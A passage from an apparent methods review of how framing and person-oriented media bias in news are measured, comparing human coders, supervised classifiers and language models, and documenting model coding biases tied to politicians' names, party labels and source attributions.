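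The amount of overcounting varies with the sample. In a second blind study, with 350 headlines, precision for threats was 0.62 and recall was 0.93, which implies that the model counted 1.5 times as many threats as the human coders. *Uncovering Temporal Framing in the News* (2026) tested the detection of references to time as a framing device and found the same tendency in models without task-specific training, which had high recall and low precision. Supervised models were more balanced.

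Sobhy used the 10,000 labelled headlines to train smaller classifiers, which then coded 902,111 headlines. These classifiers give each headline a probability for each device, and researchers usually record a device when its probability passes 0.5. Sobhy instead set a minimum precision for each device, such as 0.60 for threats and 0.70 for loaded vocabulary, and chose the threshold with the highest F1 among those that met it. For threats, the threshold rose to 0.84. With the new thresholds, the share of headlines with at least one device fell from 41.5 to 34.6 percent. Sobhy reports that the ranking of outlets stayed the same, but in the published figures *Mediapart* ranks ahead of *Causeur* before the change and just behind it afterwards.

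This correction can't remove the over-detection that the blind annotators found. Sobhy calculated precision against the language models' labels, so the higher thresholds only reduce the classifiers' false alarms relative to those labels. Precision may also fall below the minimum in the full collection, because false alarms make up a larger share of the positive codes when a device is rarer. Loaded vocabulary appeared in 24 percent of the headlines used to set the threshold but only about 17 percent of the full collection, where Sobhy estimates that precision falls from 0.73 to 0.64. The paper therefore treats its rates as upper bounds.

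### Are wording and selection separate?

An outlet can make migrants seem dangerous through its choice of words or by running one crime story after another. Sobhy wanted to know whether the classifiers measured two things here or one thing twice, which is a question of discriminant validity. For each outlet, one score measured how far its mix of wording devices differed from the average of all outlets, and another did the same for its mix of ten story types, such as crime, policy and elections. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

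JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P ÷ M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q ÷ M),

where P is the outlet's distribution, Q is the average one and M is the midpoint between them. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical.

The correlation between the two scores was 0.74, so each accounts for 54 percent of the variance in the other. Sobhy would have concluded that they measured the same thing if the correlation had been at least 0.90 and no outlet had been unusual on only one score. Six of the 25 outlets were above the median on one score but not on the other. The broadcaster TF1 Info, for example, had an unusual mix of devices but an ordinary mix of stories, and the Sunday paper *JDD* had the reverse.

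With only 25 outlets, this evidence is weaker than it seems. The 95 percent interval for the correlation runs from 0.50 to 0.94, which includes 0.90. Sobhy therefore relies more on the six outlets that score above the median on one measure and below it on the other, but some such cases are almost inevitable. If the two scores were normally distributed with a correlation of exactly 0.90, this would still happen for about 14 percent of outlets, or three or four in 25. The correlation also varies with the analysis. It is 0.56 when Sobhy leaves out rhetorical questions and 0.87 without three influential outlets.

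Comparing stories of one type is more persuasive. *Fdesouche*, a far-right news aggregator, used at least one device in 76 percent of its crime headlines, compared with 44 percent for the other outlets. A preference for crime stories can't explain that difference, though *Fdesouche* might choose more shocking crimes.

### Other frame classifiers of 2026

Jumle compared BERT and four related models on generic frames in paragraphs from web pages about the Swiss referendums. Their F1 scores, averaged over the frames, were 0.75 for BERT, 0.72 for DeBERTa and DistilBERT, and 0.70 for RoBERTa and ALBERT. Changing a single model's training settings typically moved its score by about 0.10, twice the gap between the best and worst models. The scores are probably somewhat too high, because Jumle describes no separate set of paragraphs for choosing the settings. Only six of the 185 test paragraphs had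 the human interest frame. Jumle calls the agreement between the two human coders "satisfactory" but gives no figure, so readers can't tell how close the classifiers came to it.

The bigger limitation is that Jumle removed the 68 percent of paragraphs without a frame before training and testing. A classifier trained only on the four frames would assign one of them to each of these paragraphs. Jumle found that using a first classifier to separate framed from unframed paragraphs worked better. Suppose this first classifier kept 90 percent of the 924 framed paragraphs and wrongly let through 10 percent of the 2,021 unframed ones. About 832 framed and 202 unframed paragraphs would reach the second classifier, so about a fifth of its codes would be wrong even if it coded every framed paragraph correctly.

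Scores are lower when there are more frames or languages. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool for fact-checkers with a nine-frame classifier. The classifier's average F1 is about 0.60 across nine languages, three of which were not in its training data. The tool shows users the frames under the heading "Topic", and the classifier may well be identifying topics rather than frames.

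Alonso del Barrio, Wen and Gatica-Perez (2026), in *Framing Migration News with LLMs*, asked Llama3-8B to choose one of 14 frames for each immigration article from the Media Frames Corpus. Their prompt told the model to summarise the text, name at least two possible frames and compare them before deciding. On 700 articles divided equally among the frames, the model matched the corpus label 36 percent of the time, with an F1 of 0.28, compared with a 28 percent match rate for a plain prompt. On 700 articles with the natural mix of frames, the match rate rose to 42 percent but F1 hardly changed, so the increase came mostly from the common frames.

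The same study suggests that the rest may not all be errors. Ten annotators, mostly graduate students, each chose a frame for ten of the texts. Only 32 of their 100 choices matched the corpus label. They chose between three and six different frames for every text, and for one text nobody chose the corpus label. The original coders had worked in pairs and discussed each disagreement until they settled on a label, and the corpus's creators warned that the option they discarded was not necessarily wrong. The 32 percent can't be compared with the model's 36 percent, because the researchers picked the ten texts deliberately and included five on which the model had disagreed with the corpus. Still, a label that so few new readers would choose is a poor standard for judging either coders or models.

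After choosing, the annotators read the model's reasoning and gave it an average of about 4 out of 5 for how much sense it made. For a text about a GPS device for migrants crossing the border, the model's output compared legality with security and gave plausible reasons for choosing legality. Plausible reasons are weak evidence that a code is right, since a fluent model can usually generate them for more than one frame.

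Asking about the parts of a frame may help both people and models. Otmakhova and Frermann (2025), in *Narrative Media Framing in Political Discourse*, defined each of 16 narrative frames in climate coverage as a combination of components, such as who appears as the hero or villain, whether the article fuels or resolves the conflict, and what view of society it assumes. Alpha for the components was between 0.67 and 0.82. Annotators agreed on 37 percent of articles when they chose one of the 16 frames directly, and on 63 percent when the frame was derived from their codes for the components. This supports the claim behind Matthes and Kohring's method that elements are easier to code reliably than whole frames, which Matthes and Kohring's own data did not test with a direct comparison.

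The models in that study performed poorly at identifying whole frames, with a best F1 of 0.34, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Cutting the list to three similar frames raised GPT-4o's F1 only from 0.26 to 0.27, so the number of options was not the main obstacle. Giving the models the human codes for the characters and the article's focus helped substantially more.

### How old are the models?

Several of these results come from models that researchers would no longer choose. The migration study used Llama3-8B, and the climate study used GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All four have been superseded, so their low scores are weak evidence of what a current model could do. The best models in the mpox study, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-20B, date from 2025 and have also been superseded. The French audit included Gemma 4 31B, released in April 2026, but its other two models are older and the published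 agreement figures combine all three. The BERT family is older still, though researchers continue to use it because it is cheap and runs on their own machines.

Some newer work doesn't compare models with trained coders. *Recognizing Is Not Reversing* (2026) used GLM-5.2, a recent model, to rewrite 60 news texts into 540 versions that kept the facts but made an actor look better or worse. It then tested whether other models could recognise the slant and undo it. The correct answers come from the instructions given to GLM-5.2 rather than from human coders. This allows precise control over what changes between two texts, but a slant written to order may be easier to recognise than one in real news.

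### The case for substitution

Some researchers claim that models already code better than people. In 2023, Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues compared ChatGPT with crowd workers, who are paid small sums online for short tasks, and reported that ChatGPT did better on every frame detection task. Petter Törnberg reported in 2025 that language models outperformed expert coders and supervised classifiers on political social media messages.

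The broadest case comes from 14 replications by Nakamura and colleagues, in which all but the oldest model agreed with the human coders about as well as those coders agreed with one another. One replication was deliberately difficult: it covered the presentation of climate change as a security threat, a concept that would rarely have appeared in the models' training data. Crowd workers who coded the same texts did much worse than the models. Like the models, though, they disagreed more on the texts that divided the human coders, as one would expect if the texts and coding rules were the source of the difficulty. The main results held when the team repeated the exercise for three studies with the original, more detailed codebooks.

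Every score in this field that compares a model with reference labels counts each disagreement as a model error, even though the human coder may be wrong or the text may allow both readings. If models and attentive people agree equally well and have difficulty with the same texts, Nakamura and colleagues see little reason to prefer the human codes for their quality. A model that costs less and can code the whole collection would then be the better choice.

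The claim that models outperform people rests on narrow evidence. Gilardi compared ChatGPT with crowd workers and used trained annotators as the standard, so the result can't show that ChatGPT was better than trained annotators. Kunjar and colleagues also note that ChatGPT's accuracy ranged from 30 to 80 percent depending on the dataset. Törnberg used short messages, whereas a news article can contain several frames and quote people who promote opposing ones. Each of Nakamura's tasks was a yes-or-no question about one political concept. In the French audit, which is closer to news framing and used annotators from outside the project, the models fell short of human agreement on every device.

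The human baselines differ as well. Nakamura's coders deliberately avoided discussion because it would have given them information that the models lacked. Kunjar and colleagues regard discussion as essential to coding frames and attribute the models' weaker performance largely to their inability to join it. The two studies' coding results are closer than their conclusions suggest, since in both, good models roughly matched people who had not yet talked to one another.

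The disagreement is therefore about what discussion adds. If coders mostly settle on rules they could write down, those rules belong in the codebook, where a model or a new human coder can use them. Nakamura's experiment suggests this is possible, since a clearer codebook raised agreement among people and with several models. If coders instead acquire a shared sense of the frame that no written rule captures, a model will miss it, but so will another research team trying to replicate the study. Kunjar's team gave a model feedback on its codes and saw no significant improvement, but tried this only with the small Llama model. A better test would give the notes from the coders' discussion to a current model and to a newly recruited person, and score both on articles the original coders had not discussed.

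## How is bias toward persons in the news measured?

An accurate report of a mayor's fraud conviction will portray the mayor negatively, so a negative tone alone does not show bias against a person. Hamborg and colleagues therefore compare only articles about the same event. The reporters then start from much the same facts, so differences in how they portray the mayor come mostly from their choice of words, sources and details.

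Comparing newspapers' overall average tone would be misleading. Suppose two newspapers both give the mayor a tone of −0.5 when they cover a scandal and +0.5 when they cover a success. The first covers eight scandals and two successes, and the second covers two scandals and eight successes. Their averages are −0.3 and +0.3, although they treat the mayor the same way in each kind of event. The gap comes from which events they cover. That may be a bias too, but a researcher would have to measure it separately.

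Comparing newspapers can't show which one is right. If nine papers condemn a mayor and a tenth doesn't, the tenth may be partisan, or its reporter may be the only one who read the court's judgment. If all ten share a slant, comparing them won't reveal it, and the researcher needs an outside record such as court files.

### From mentions to a score

Hamborg's method, person-oriented framing analysis, has five steps.

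1. Gather articles about one political event. The user supplies links, and the software extracts each headline, lead paragraph and main text.
2. Link all mentions of each person. The software collects phrases that might refer to someone and merges those that refer to the same person, within and across articles. It has to recognise labels that are interchangeable only in coverage of this event, such as "freedom fighters" and "terrorists".
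3. Classify the sentiment of each mention. A neural network reads the sentence and codes its attitude toward that person as positive, neutral or negative. This is target-dependent sentiment, so one sentence can be negative toward the mayor and positive toward a charity worker.
4. Combine the mentions into a score for each person in each article.
5. Group the articles that portray people similarly.

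The score in step 4 is

score = Σ w(m) × s(m) ÷ M,

where the sum runs over the person's mentions m in the article. The sentiment s(m) is 1, 0 or −1, and the weight w(m) is larger for mentions near the beginning. M is the number of mentions of whichever person the article mentions most.

Suppose an article about the tent camp mentions the mayor four times, more than anyone else, and the classifier codes the mentions as positive, negative, negative and neutral. With equal weights the score is (1 − 1 − 1 + 0) ÷ 4, or −0.25, so the article counts as critical of the mayor. If the first mention counts double, the score is (2 − 1 − 1 + 0) ÷ 4, or 0, and the same article counts as balanced.

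The choice of M also affects the score. If the same article mentioned a council leader eight times, the mayor's score with equal weights would be −1 ÷ 8, or −0.125. Dividing by M keeps minor figures from influencing the groups too much, but it makes the score reflect prominence as well as tone, so a score near zero can mean balanced coverage, neutral coverage or a brief appearance.

For step 5, Hamborg and colleagues tried two methods. The simpler one finds the person the articles mention most often overall and sorts the articles by whether they portray that person mostly positively, ambivalently or mostly negatively. The other uses the scores of all persons and applies k-means, a clustering algorithm, to divide the articles into three groups, putting articles with similar scores together. Like Ward's method, k-means produces groups whether or not the coverage contains distinct perspectives.

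### How accurate are the steps?

In 2021, the linking step had an F1 of 81.7 out of 100, compared with 75.3 for the best alternative, and the sentiment step had an F1 of 83.1. The system would probably score lower on both steps with ordinary news.

*Revealing Media Bias in News Articles* (Hamborg, 2023) reports an F1 of 88.7 for linking mentions of individual persons, compared with 81.9 for the best earlier method. But people had already marked the mentions used in this test. In practice, software has to find the mentions first, and Hamborg expects lower performance in that case.

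Five crowd workers labelled each sentence for sentiment, and Hamborg kept only the 50.6 percent of sentences on which at least four agreed. When the team instead combined the answers using a looser rule from a Twitter dataset, the models' F1 was only 53.4. Much of that drop may come from poor labels, since the looser labels also matched those of trained students far less well. Still, real articles contain the kind of sentences that divided the crowd workers, and a test that excludes them doesn't measure how the classifier codes them.

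Some of these sentences have no single correct label. In one sentence from an earlier trial, the Trump administration had "worked tirelessly" against a green economy, for example by opening an Arctic wildlife refuge to drilling. The coders labeled it negative toward the administration, but Hamborg points out that a reader who cares most about economic growth might find it positive.

Progress since 2021 is easier to document for sentiment than for linking. *Large Language Models in Targeted Sentiment Analysis* (2024) tested language models on sentences from Russian news. Without any training examples, they did about as well as fine-tuned BERT models from a 2023 competition, and fine-tuning Flan-T5 models improved F1 by about 10 percent. Most of the models did better on English translations than on the Russian originals. These results come from different sentences, so they can't be compared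 with the 83.1. Today's models are much stronger and would probably do better at both steps, but this needs testing on slanted coverage, where the labels are hardest to link.

Errors accumulate from one step to the next. If the two F1 scores from 2021 roughly approximate the chances of handling a mention correctly at each step, and the errors are independent, the system gets both steps right for 0.817 × 0.831, or 68 percent of mentions. Random errors partly cancel out over a long article, but systematic ones do not. If the linking step misses one of the two negative mentions of the mayor because the reporter used an unusual insult instead of a name, the score changes from −0.25 to (1 − 1 + 0) ÷ 3, or 0. Insults are probably harder to link than names, so this kind of error would make the most hostile newspapers look milder than they are.

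The classifier can also attach a sentiment to the wrong person. Hamborg examined a sample of 50 of its mistakes and found that 14 percent involved confusion with somebody else in the sentence. The share was 20 percent in a test on sentences that mention several people.

### What polarity keeps and loses

Person-oriented framing analysis measures polarity, or how positively or negatively the news portrays a person. Hamborg and colleagues consider polarity a basic effect of framing. They wanted to approximate a manual frame analysis, but researchers usually create frames for one research question, and they meant their system to work on any policy event, so it doesn't identify frames in Entman's sense.

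Polarity records the direction of the judgement on a person, which is only part of moral evaluation, one of Entman's four elements. It leaves out the other three, which are the problem, the cause and the remedy. One article may criticise the mayor for evicting 120 people from the tent camp, and another for having let the camp stand so long. Both would get a negative score and could end up in the same group, although their frames are nearly opposite. The score also treats a quoted attack like the newspaper's own words, and quotations were the most common way of expressing sentiment in a sample of the training sentences.

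Polarity also doesn't distinguish between kinds of portrayal. A corrupt mayor and an incompetent one are both negative, while a victim, as Hamborg notes, has neither positive nor negative polarity. Hamborg had first tried to capture such differences with 29 "frame properties", including aggressor, victim, competent and powerful. Coders applied them to 50 articles, but even after six rounds of codebook revisions their average pairwise agreement was only 0.65. A program then searched for words similar in meaning to those listed for each property. Its results for five articles about a 2018 lawsuit by the Democratic Party showed that left-wing outlets portrayed Donald Trump as an aggressor more strongly than right-wing ones did. The results showed no clear pattern for whether people seemed reasonable, because articles conveyed this through people's actions and seldom through single words.

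Current language models can interpret described actions, so there is less technical reason than before to measure only polarity. Coders still find it hard to agree on finer categories.

There is little evidence on whether polarity can still lead to the right groups. Hamborg read the articles in each group to see what frames they shared. For the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, grouping by the most frequently mentioned person produced two groups that favoured gun control and one that favoured gun rights, so two of the three groups shared a position. For the Australian bushfires, no method produced consistently meaningful groups, since the coverage was mostly about damage to nature and the economy. The only direct comparison with a manual frame analysis covers eight articles about a Republican primary debate. The method's groups matched the manual frames better than the alternatives' groups did,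 but Hamborg says this example cannot serve as an evaluation.

### Is awareness of bias evidence of validity?

The main evidence for the method is a user experiment. Hamborg and colleagues showed 160 American crowd workers overviews of an event's coverage and randomly varied how the overview grouped the articles. To measure "bias-awareness", they mainly asked whether respondents had wanted to compare and contrast the articles. Some overviews explained how the grouping worked. Others used generic labels such as "Perspective 1", so respondents couldn't tell what the groups were based on. The table shows the increase in awareness over a plain list of articles.

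| Articles grouped by | Grouping explained | Generic labels |
|---|---|---|
| Political leaning of the outlet | 21.3% | 8.5% (not significant) |
| Tone toward the most frequently mentioned person | 17.8% | 13.4% |
| Tone toward all persons | Not tested | 17.5% |
| Chance | Not tested | 6.7% (not significant) |

Grouping by political leaning worked best when respondents knew about it, perhaps because left and right are familiar ideas. With generic labels, only the two groupings by tone had significant effects. Because the overviews with generic labels all looked alike, Hamborg and colleagues argue that the difference must come from the groups themselves, and that the method therefore finds biases really present in the articles. The pattern was stronger for the second event each respondent saw, where grouping by tone toward all persons raised awareness by 26.5 percent and random grouping by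 8.4 percent.

With generic labels, the gap between random grouping and grouping by the most frequently mentioned person is 6.7 percentage points. This could easily be due to chance, since the standard errors of the two estimates are 5.9 and 5.0 points. In a pre-study with 98 respondents, described in *How to Effectively Identify and Communicate Person-Targeting Media Bias* (Hamborg, Spinde and colleagues, 2021), random groups had an effect of 5.76, almost as large as the 6.13 for real groups. The team concluded that merely pointing out possible biases makes people more aware of them.

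Two further results from the main experiment suggest that awareness doesn't rise with the quality of the measurement. Replacing a standard linking program with Hamborg's more accurate one raised awareness by only 1 percent, which was not significant. Respondents were also about as keen to compare articles on the bushfires as articles on gun control or abortion, although the researchers had chosen the bushfires because they expected little polarisation. The sample may have been too small to detect such differences, but if awareness reflected the amount of bias in the coverage, it should have varied by topic.

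Even a large and reliable effect would show only that the overview encourages readers to compare articles, which is worthwhile in a news app. But a content analyst who wants to report that one newspaper is biased against the mayor needs to know whether the scores match what careful readers find in the articles. Hamborg proposes testing this in future work, using manual frame analyses as the benchmark.

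### Coding roles instead of polarity

Coding a person's role in the story is a compromise between coding polarity and coding a full frame. In *Entity Framing and Role Portrayal in the News*, Mahmoud, Xie and colleagues (2025) had people code whether articles portray someone as a protagonist, an antagonist or an innocent. These main roles divide into 22 finer ones, which keep distinctions that polarity loses. Antagonists, for example, include the corrupt, the incompetent and the tyrant, and innocents include the victim and the scapegoat. The coders could also assign roles to groups, organisations and countries. They assigned roles to more than 5,800 mentions in 1,378 articles about climate change and the war in Ukraine, written in Bulgarian, English, Hindi, Portuguese and Russian.

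Krippendorff's alpha was 0.46 for English and 0.56 overall, below Krippendorff's lower cut-off of 0.667. Only Bulgarian, at 0.73, was above it. Coders had to decide which mentions were central to the story as well as which role to give them, so some of the disagreement may be about which mentions were central. Experienced curators then reviewed the codes and resolved differences, so the final labels are probably better than alpha suggests.

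Mahmoud and colleagues tested a fine-tuned XLM-R transformer and GPT-4o. They gave GPT-4o either one prompt for both levels of role or two prompts, the first for the main role and the second for the finer one. In the table, micro F1 pools all the codes, while macro F1 gives each of the 22 roles equal weight.

| Model | Accuracy, main role | Micro F1, finer roles | Macro F1, finer roles |
|---|---|---|---|
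| XLM-R | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o, one prompt | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o, two prompts | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

The models did fairly well on the main roles and poorly on the finer ones, especially the rare ones. Using two prompts barely changed accuracy on the main roles but lowered both scores for the finer roles. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this is partly because errors carry over from the first prompt to the second. If the first answer wrongly makes the mayor a protagonist, the second can't give the correct finer role, "corrupt". The tests also left out the linking problem, because the models were told which mention to code. A current model might do considerably better.

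An earlier study, *Conflicts, Villains, Resolutions* (Frermann, Li and colleagues, 2023), found even less agreement. Coders looked for a hero, a villain and a victim in 428 British and American articles about climate change. Alpha was 0.40 for whether an article contained a given role. When at least two coders found the role, they named exactly the same entity 41 percent of the time. A more lenient measure based on shared words averaged only 0.45, so differences in wording explain little of the disagreement. The team used the roles to explore the data but did not train models to predict them.

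Yet the roles differed between outlets in ways most people would expect. Right-leaning outlets were more likely to cast environmental activists as villains and polluting industries as heroes or victims, while left-leaning outlets mostly cast industry as the villain. The coders had not been told which outlet each article came from. This is known-groups evidence that the roles reflect real differences in coverage, despite the disagreement. Polarity would miss some of these differences, because an article can show a company as a victim without showing it in a good light.

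Low agreement may not be inevitable. Coders in Otmakhova and Frermann's later climate study agreed better on the components of a narrative, including who appears as hero or villain. These components were broader than the individual mentions that Mahmoud and colleagues coded, which probably made them easier to agree on.

### A language-model pipeline from 2026

Language models can combine several of Hamborg's steps in one prompt. Hoxha and Qirici (2026), in *From Entity Mentions to Tone*, used a cloud-hosted Gemma 4 model to find the people in 8,358 Albanian news articles and classify sentiment. They then compared how 124 outlets covered public figures. Their method required no labelled training data, which is an advantage for a language with few tools of its own.

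But they prompted the model for one sentiment code per article, not one per person. A person's score at an outlet is the share of positive articles that mention the person minus the share of negative ones. An article that praises the mayor's response to a deadly flood could lower the mayor's score because its overall tone is grim. The pipeline groups articles into events, but its scores for persons combine all the events an outlet covered, so an outlet that reports more scandals will look more hostile, as in the example of the two newspapers. The model's codes may also depend partly on the politician's name, a risk that Hoxha and Qirici acknowledge.

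Hoxha and Qirici had no human labels to check the model's results against, so they compared the results with those of GDELT, a large news database that also labels articles automatically. The two systems gave the same sentiment code to 58.7 percent of the 3,612 articles that both had labelled. The model found about 70 percent of the people GDELT had found, but only 30 percent of the people it named were also in GDELT. Hoxha and Qirici accept that GDELT is not a gold standard. The comparison can't show which system is wrong when they disagree, and they may agree because they made the same mistakes.

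The results give reason for doubt. The model returned names of people for only 8 percent of the articles, so each comparison uses very few articles. For the Albanian politician Edi Rama, the largest contrast was between one site, where the model coded all ten articles negative, and another, where it coded most of the eight articles positive. The prompt also asked for a numerical score from −1 to 1, and the ten negative articles averaged +0.19. A researcher using the labels would therefore find the first site uniformly hostile to Rama, while one using the scores would find it mildly favourable.

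## How do a model's errors depend on the text it codes?

When a model codes a mention of a mayor, the code should depend only on how the article portrays the mayor. If it also depends on the mayor's name or the newspaper, the model will make more errors for some politicians and papers than for others, and researchers may report those errors as slant.

An error is random, in the sense that matters here, if the coder is equally likely to make it whatever the other features of the text. It is text-dependent if its probability varies with features such as the outlet, the topic, the wording or the person named. Write y for an article's true code, c for the recorded code and x for one of these features. Errors are random if

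P(c = 1 | y, x) = P(c = 1 | y)

for every value of x. If x is the newspaper, this means that the coder finds the same share of the articles that carry the frame in every paper, and has the same rate of false alarms among those that lack it.

The tabloid and the broadsheet in the earlier example both use the public safety frame in 30 percent of their articles. If a coder misses the frame in 10 percent of the articles that carry it and wrongly records it in 10 percent of the others, the recorded share at both papers will average 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 34 percent, which is too high. A false gap appears only if the error rates differ between the papers, as they did when the tabloid's lurid vocabulary caused extra false alarms.

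Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* that a model with high overall accuracy can still make errors that depend on the text. A model that codes 95 percent of 1,000 articles correctly makes 50 mistakes. If all 50 fall among the 100 articles from one tabloid, half the codes for that tabloid are wrong.

The direct test is to compare a model's codes with human codes for the same texts and check whether its errors vary with features of the text or its author. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023) did this in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* for the interviews with Rohingya refugees and their hosts, regressing each model's errors on the speakers' characteristics, including refugee status, sex and education. The language models' errors often varied with these characteristics, but those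 of small classifiers trained on the team's own human codes did so for only one of the 19 codes. The language models in that test are long out of date, but the comparison suggests that the pattern of a model's errors depends on its training data.

A language model learns about a word from the words that appear around it in its training text. If a far-right party's name often appears near reports of discrimination, the model will associate the two. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, argue that the model then uses the party's name as a clue when it codes a new statement, much as a person would. This complicates research on news, because a model's associations with a politician come partly from the kind of coverage whose slant the researcher wants to measure. Vallejo Vera and Driggers acknowledge that they cannot confirm the mechanism, because outsiders know so little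 about how developers train the models. But researchers can change one feature of a text, keep the rest the same and see whether the model codes it differently.

### The same sentence with another name

In ordinary news, a model may code two politicians differently because they did different things. To rule this out, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, changed only the politician's name in each sentence. They chose 450 sentences from European news, with equal numbers of positive, neutral and negative ones, and rejected any that only made sense for the original person, such as a sentence about "IMF director Christine Lagarde". They then put each of 1,319 politicians' names into every sentence and had seven models code the sentiment toward the named person, in six languages. This produced 593,550 codes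 for each model in each language, and nearly 25 million altogether.

To measure how much the codes varied, the team calculated an entropy for each sentence:

H = −Σ p(k) × log₂ p(k),

where p(k) is the share of names for which the model gave code k, and the sum runs over positive, neutral and negative. If every name gets the same code, H is 0. If a sentence is coded negative for 30 percent of the names and neutral for 70 percent, H is −0.3 × log₂ 0.3 − 0.7 × log₂ 0.7, or 0.88 bits. The maximum, when the three codes are equally common, is 1.58. A model's inconsistency is its average entropy over the 450 sentences, and it was above zero for every model in every language.

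Entropy does not show which politicians the variation favours. In the example, the 30 percent could be a random mix of politicians or all belong to the far right, and H would be the same. A model that coded everything as neutral would have an inconsistency of 0, the best possible score, even though its codes would be useless. Elbouanani and colleagues therefore also looked at accuracy and at the average sentiment for each political alignment. The models gave more positive codes to politicians of the left, centre-left and centre, and more negative codes to those of the right and far right. This pattern was stronger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese.

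The effect was also stronger in larger models. Qwen-72B and Llama 3-70B favoured some alignments over others more than Qwen-7B and Llama 3-8B did, and they did so more consistently across languages. Yet the larger models were generally more accurate on the original sentences. In French, for example, F1 was 0.66 for Llama 3-8B and 0.74 for Llama 3-70B. A researcher who chooses the model with the best F1 may therefore get one that depends more on the name. This evidence comes from only two pairs of models, both several generations old, so it can't show that today's much stronger models are worse, but it is a reason not to assume that the problem disappears as models improve.

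Replacing the real names with invented ones removed most of the differences between alignments. GPT-4 made up a name for each politician to match the person's sex, year of birth and country. Inconsistency fell, and accuracy usually rose slightly. Since the invented names kept those traits, most of the original effect must have come from what the models had learned about the real politicians. Women's names still got slightly more positive codes than men's, and Russian and other non-Western names got more negative ones. Three of the ten invented names with the lowest scores began with Vladimir. But the lowest score for any invented name was −0.06, compared with −0.28 for Marine Le Pen and −0.23 for Donald Trump.

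Not all the variation between real names is error. In one of the selected sentences, a man recommends that Mussolini and Hitler develop closer ties, and the experiment replaces Mussolini's name. Careful human coders might also code that sentence differently if the name were Angela Merkel's. The experiment also used single sentences. The name may matter less in a whole article, which gives a model more context, though the article will also repeat the name many times.

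### The same statement from another source

Party labels can have a similar effect. In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) gave ten coders 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos, with party labels assigned at random. The coders recorded whether each statement was positive, negative or neutral toward immigration. They coded statements more positively when the label was Green and more negatively when it was that of the far-right Freedom Party. The labels of the two mainstream parties made no difference.

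Vallejo Vera and Driggers gave the same statements and instructions to two GPT and two Llama models, with each label and without one. For the models taken together, all four labels, including the mainstream ones, shifted the codes. In an earlier version of the study, *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024), they estimated that the Green label raised the probability of a positive code for a typical statement with an ambiguous stance by 22 percentage points for people and 46 for the models. Averaged over all the statements, many of which are clear without a label, the effect on the models was 14 points.

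The direction of the changes may matter more than their size. When statements carried the centre-left label, GPT-4o changed 18 percent of its codes from neutral to positive and none from neutral to negative. Human coders made both changes about equally often, so their changes would largely cancel out in an average, but the model's would not. Agreement with the human coders also varied by label. For GPT-4o, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 when the statements carried the centre-left label and 0.37 when the same statements carried the far-right one. A single overall figure would hide this difference. Repeated runs wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the Llama models gave almost identical codes in all ten runs.

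The party labels mattered much less for another 200 political statements, most of them on less divisive subjects, and the models showed no systematic preference between parties. This fits the proposed mechanism, since a party's name is a useful clue only if the party is known for a position on the issue. A model that is unaffected by party labels on one issue may therefore still be affected by them on another.

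Nationality worked in much the same way in a larger experiment by Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*. Four models wrote 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten conditions, which makes 192,000 ratings. In one condition the prompt named no source. In the others it attributed the statement to a person, to someone from China, France or the United States, or to a language model. Without a source, average agreement was above 90 percent for every pairing of models. When the prompt attributed the statements to "a person from China", agreement fell, most of all on international politics:

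| Model | Change in agreement on international politics, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.4 |
| Grok 2 | −14.2 |
| Mistral | −4.5 (not significant) |
| o3-mini | −2.6 |

DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence fell from 85 percent to 0 when the source changed from "a person" to "a person from China". The explanation in its output was that a Chinese person would be expected to hold the opposite view. Grok 2's agreement with a statement for universal public healthcare similarly fell from 95 percent to 0 when the source became American. Germani and Spitale infer that the models were checking whether the statement fitted the supposed speaker's country. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement was slightly higher for statements from Chinese people than for unattributed ones. A researcher therefore can't correct the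 codes by subtracting a fixed "China effect".

Asking a model whether it agrees is different from asking it to apply a codebook, which gives it a definition to follow. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how a source can change a model's reading than of how large the change would be in content analysis.

Camuffo and colleagues measured the effect of prestige by having a model choose repeatedly between two business plans and adding a line that named a backer. Naming Elon Musk or Peter Thiel shifted the choices by about 13 percentage points compared with an unknown name. They call this a halo effect, but the question was which business was more likely to succeed, and a famous investor's money is a reason to expect success. The same line would be irrelevant if the question were which plan was better written. Changing the role assigned in the prompt from the founder of the company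 to an environmental activist moved the choices by 85 points. A role in the prompt applies to every text, so it need not favour one newspaper over another, although it could if an activist's outlook affects some topics more than others. Both results come from a single pair of business plans, and we can't tell from repeating the choice 20 times how other texts would fare.

### The same event under another headline

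Unlike names and sources, wording is not separate from the frame. In *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) tested how changing only a headline's wording affects models' ratings. They wrote five Chinese headlines for each of 30 real and 30 invented events: an objective one, one with a negative verb, one with emotional wording and an approximate number, one with a positive slant, and one in the passive voice. Four Chinese models released in 2026 or shortly before rated the severity of the event and how misleading the headline was, both on five-point scales. Zhou and Zhang also collected 29 pairs of real headlines, each with one objective and one manipulative headline. The table gives the change in severity ratings compared with the objective headline, and how much of the bias disappeared when the models also received the article.

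| Model | Emotional headline | Positive headline | Real manipulative headline | Reduction with the article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | +0.65 | −0.47 | +0.19 | 75% |
| Dots3-note-preview | +0.88 | −0.52 | +0.54 | 80% |
| LongCat-2.0 | +0.71 | −0.34 | +0.32 | 64% |
| MiMo-v2.5-pro | +0.76 | −0.47 | +0.39 | 54% |

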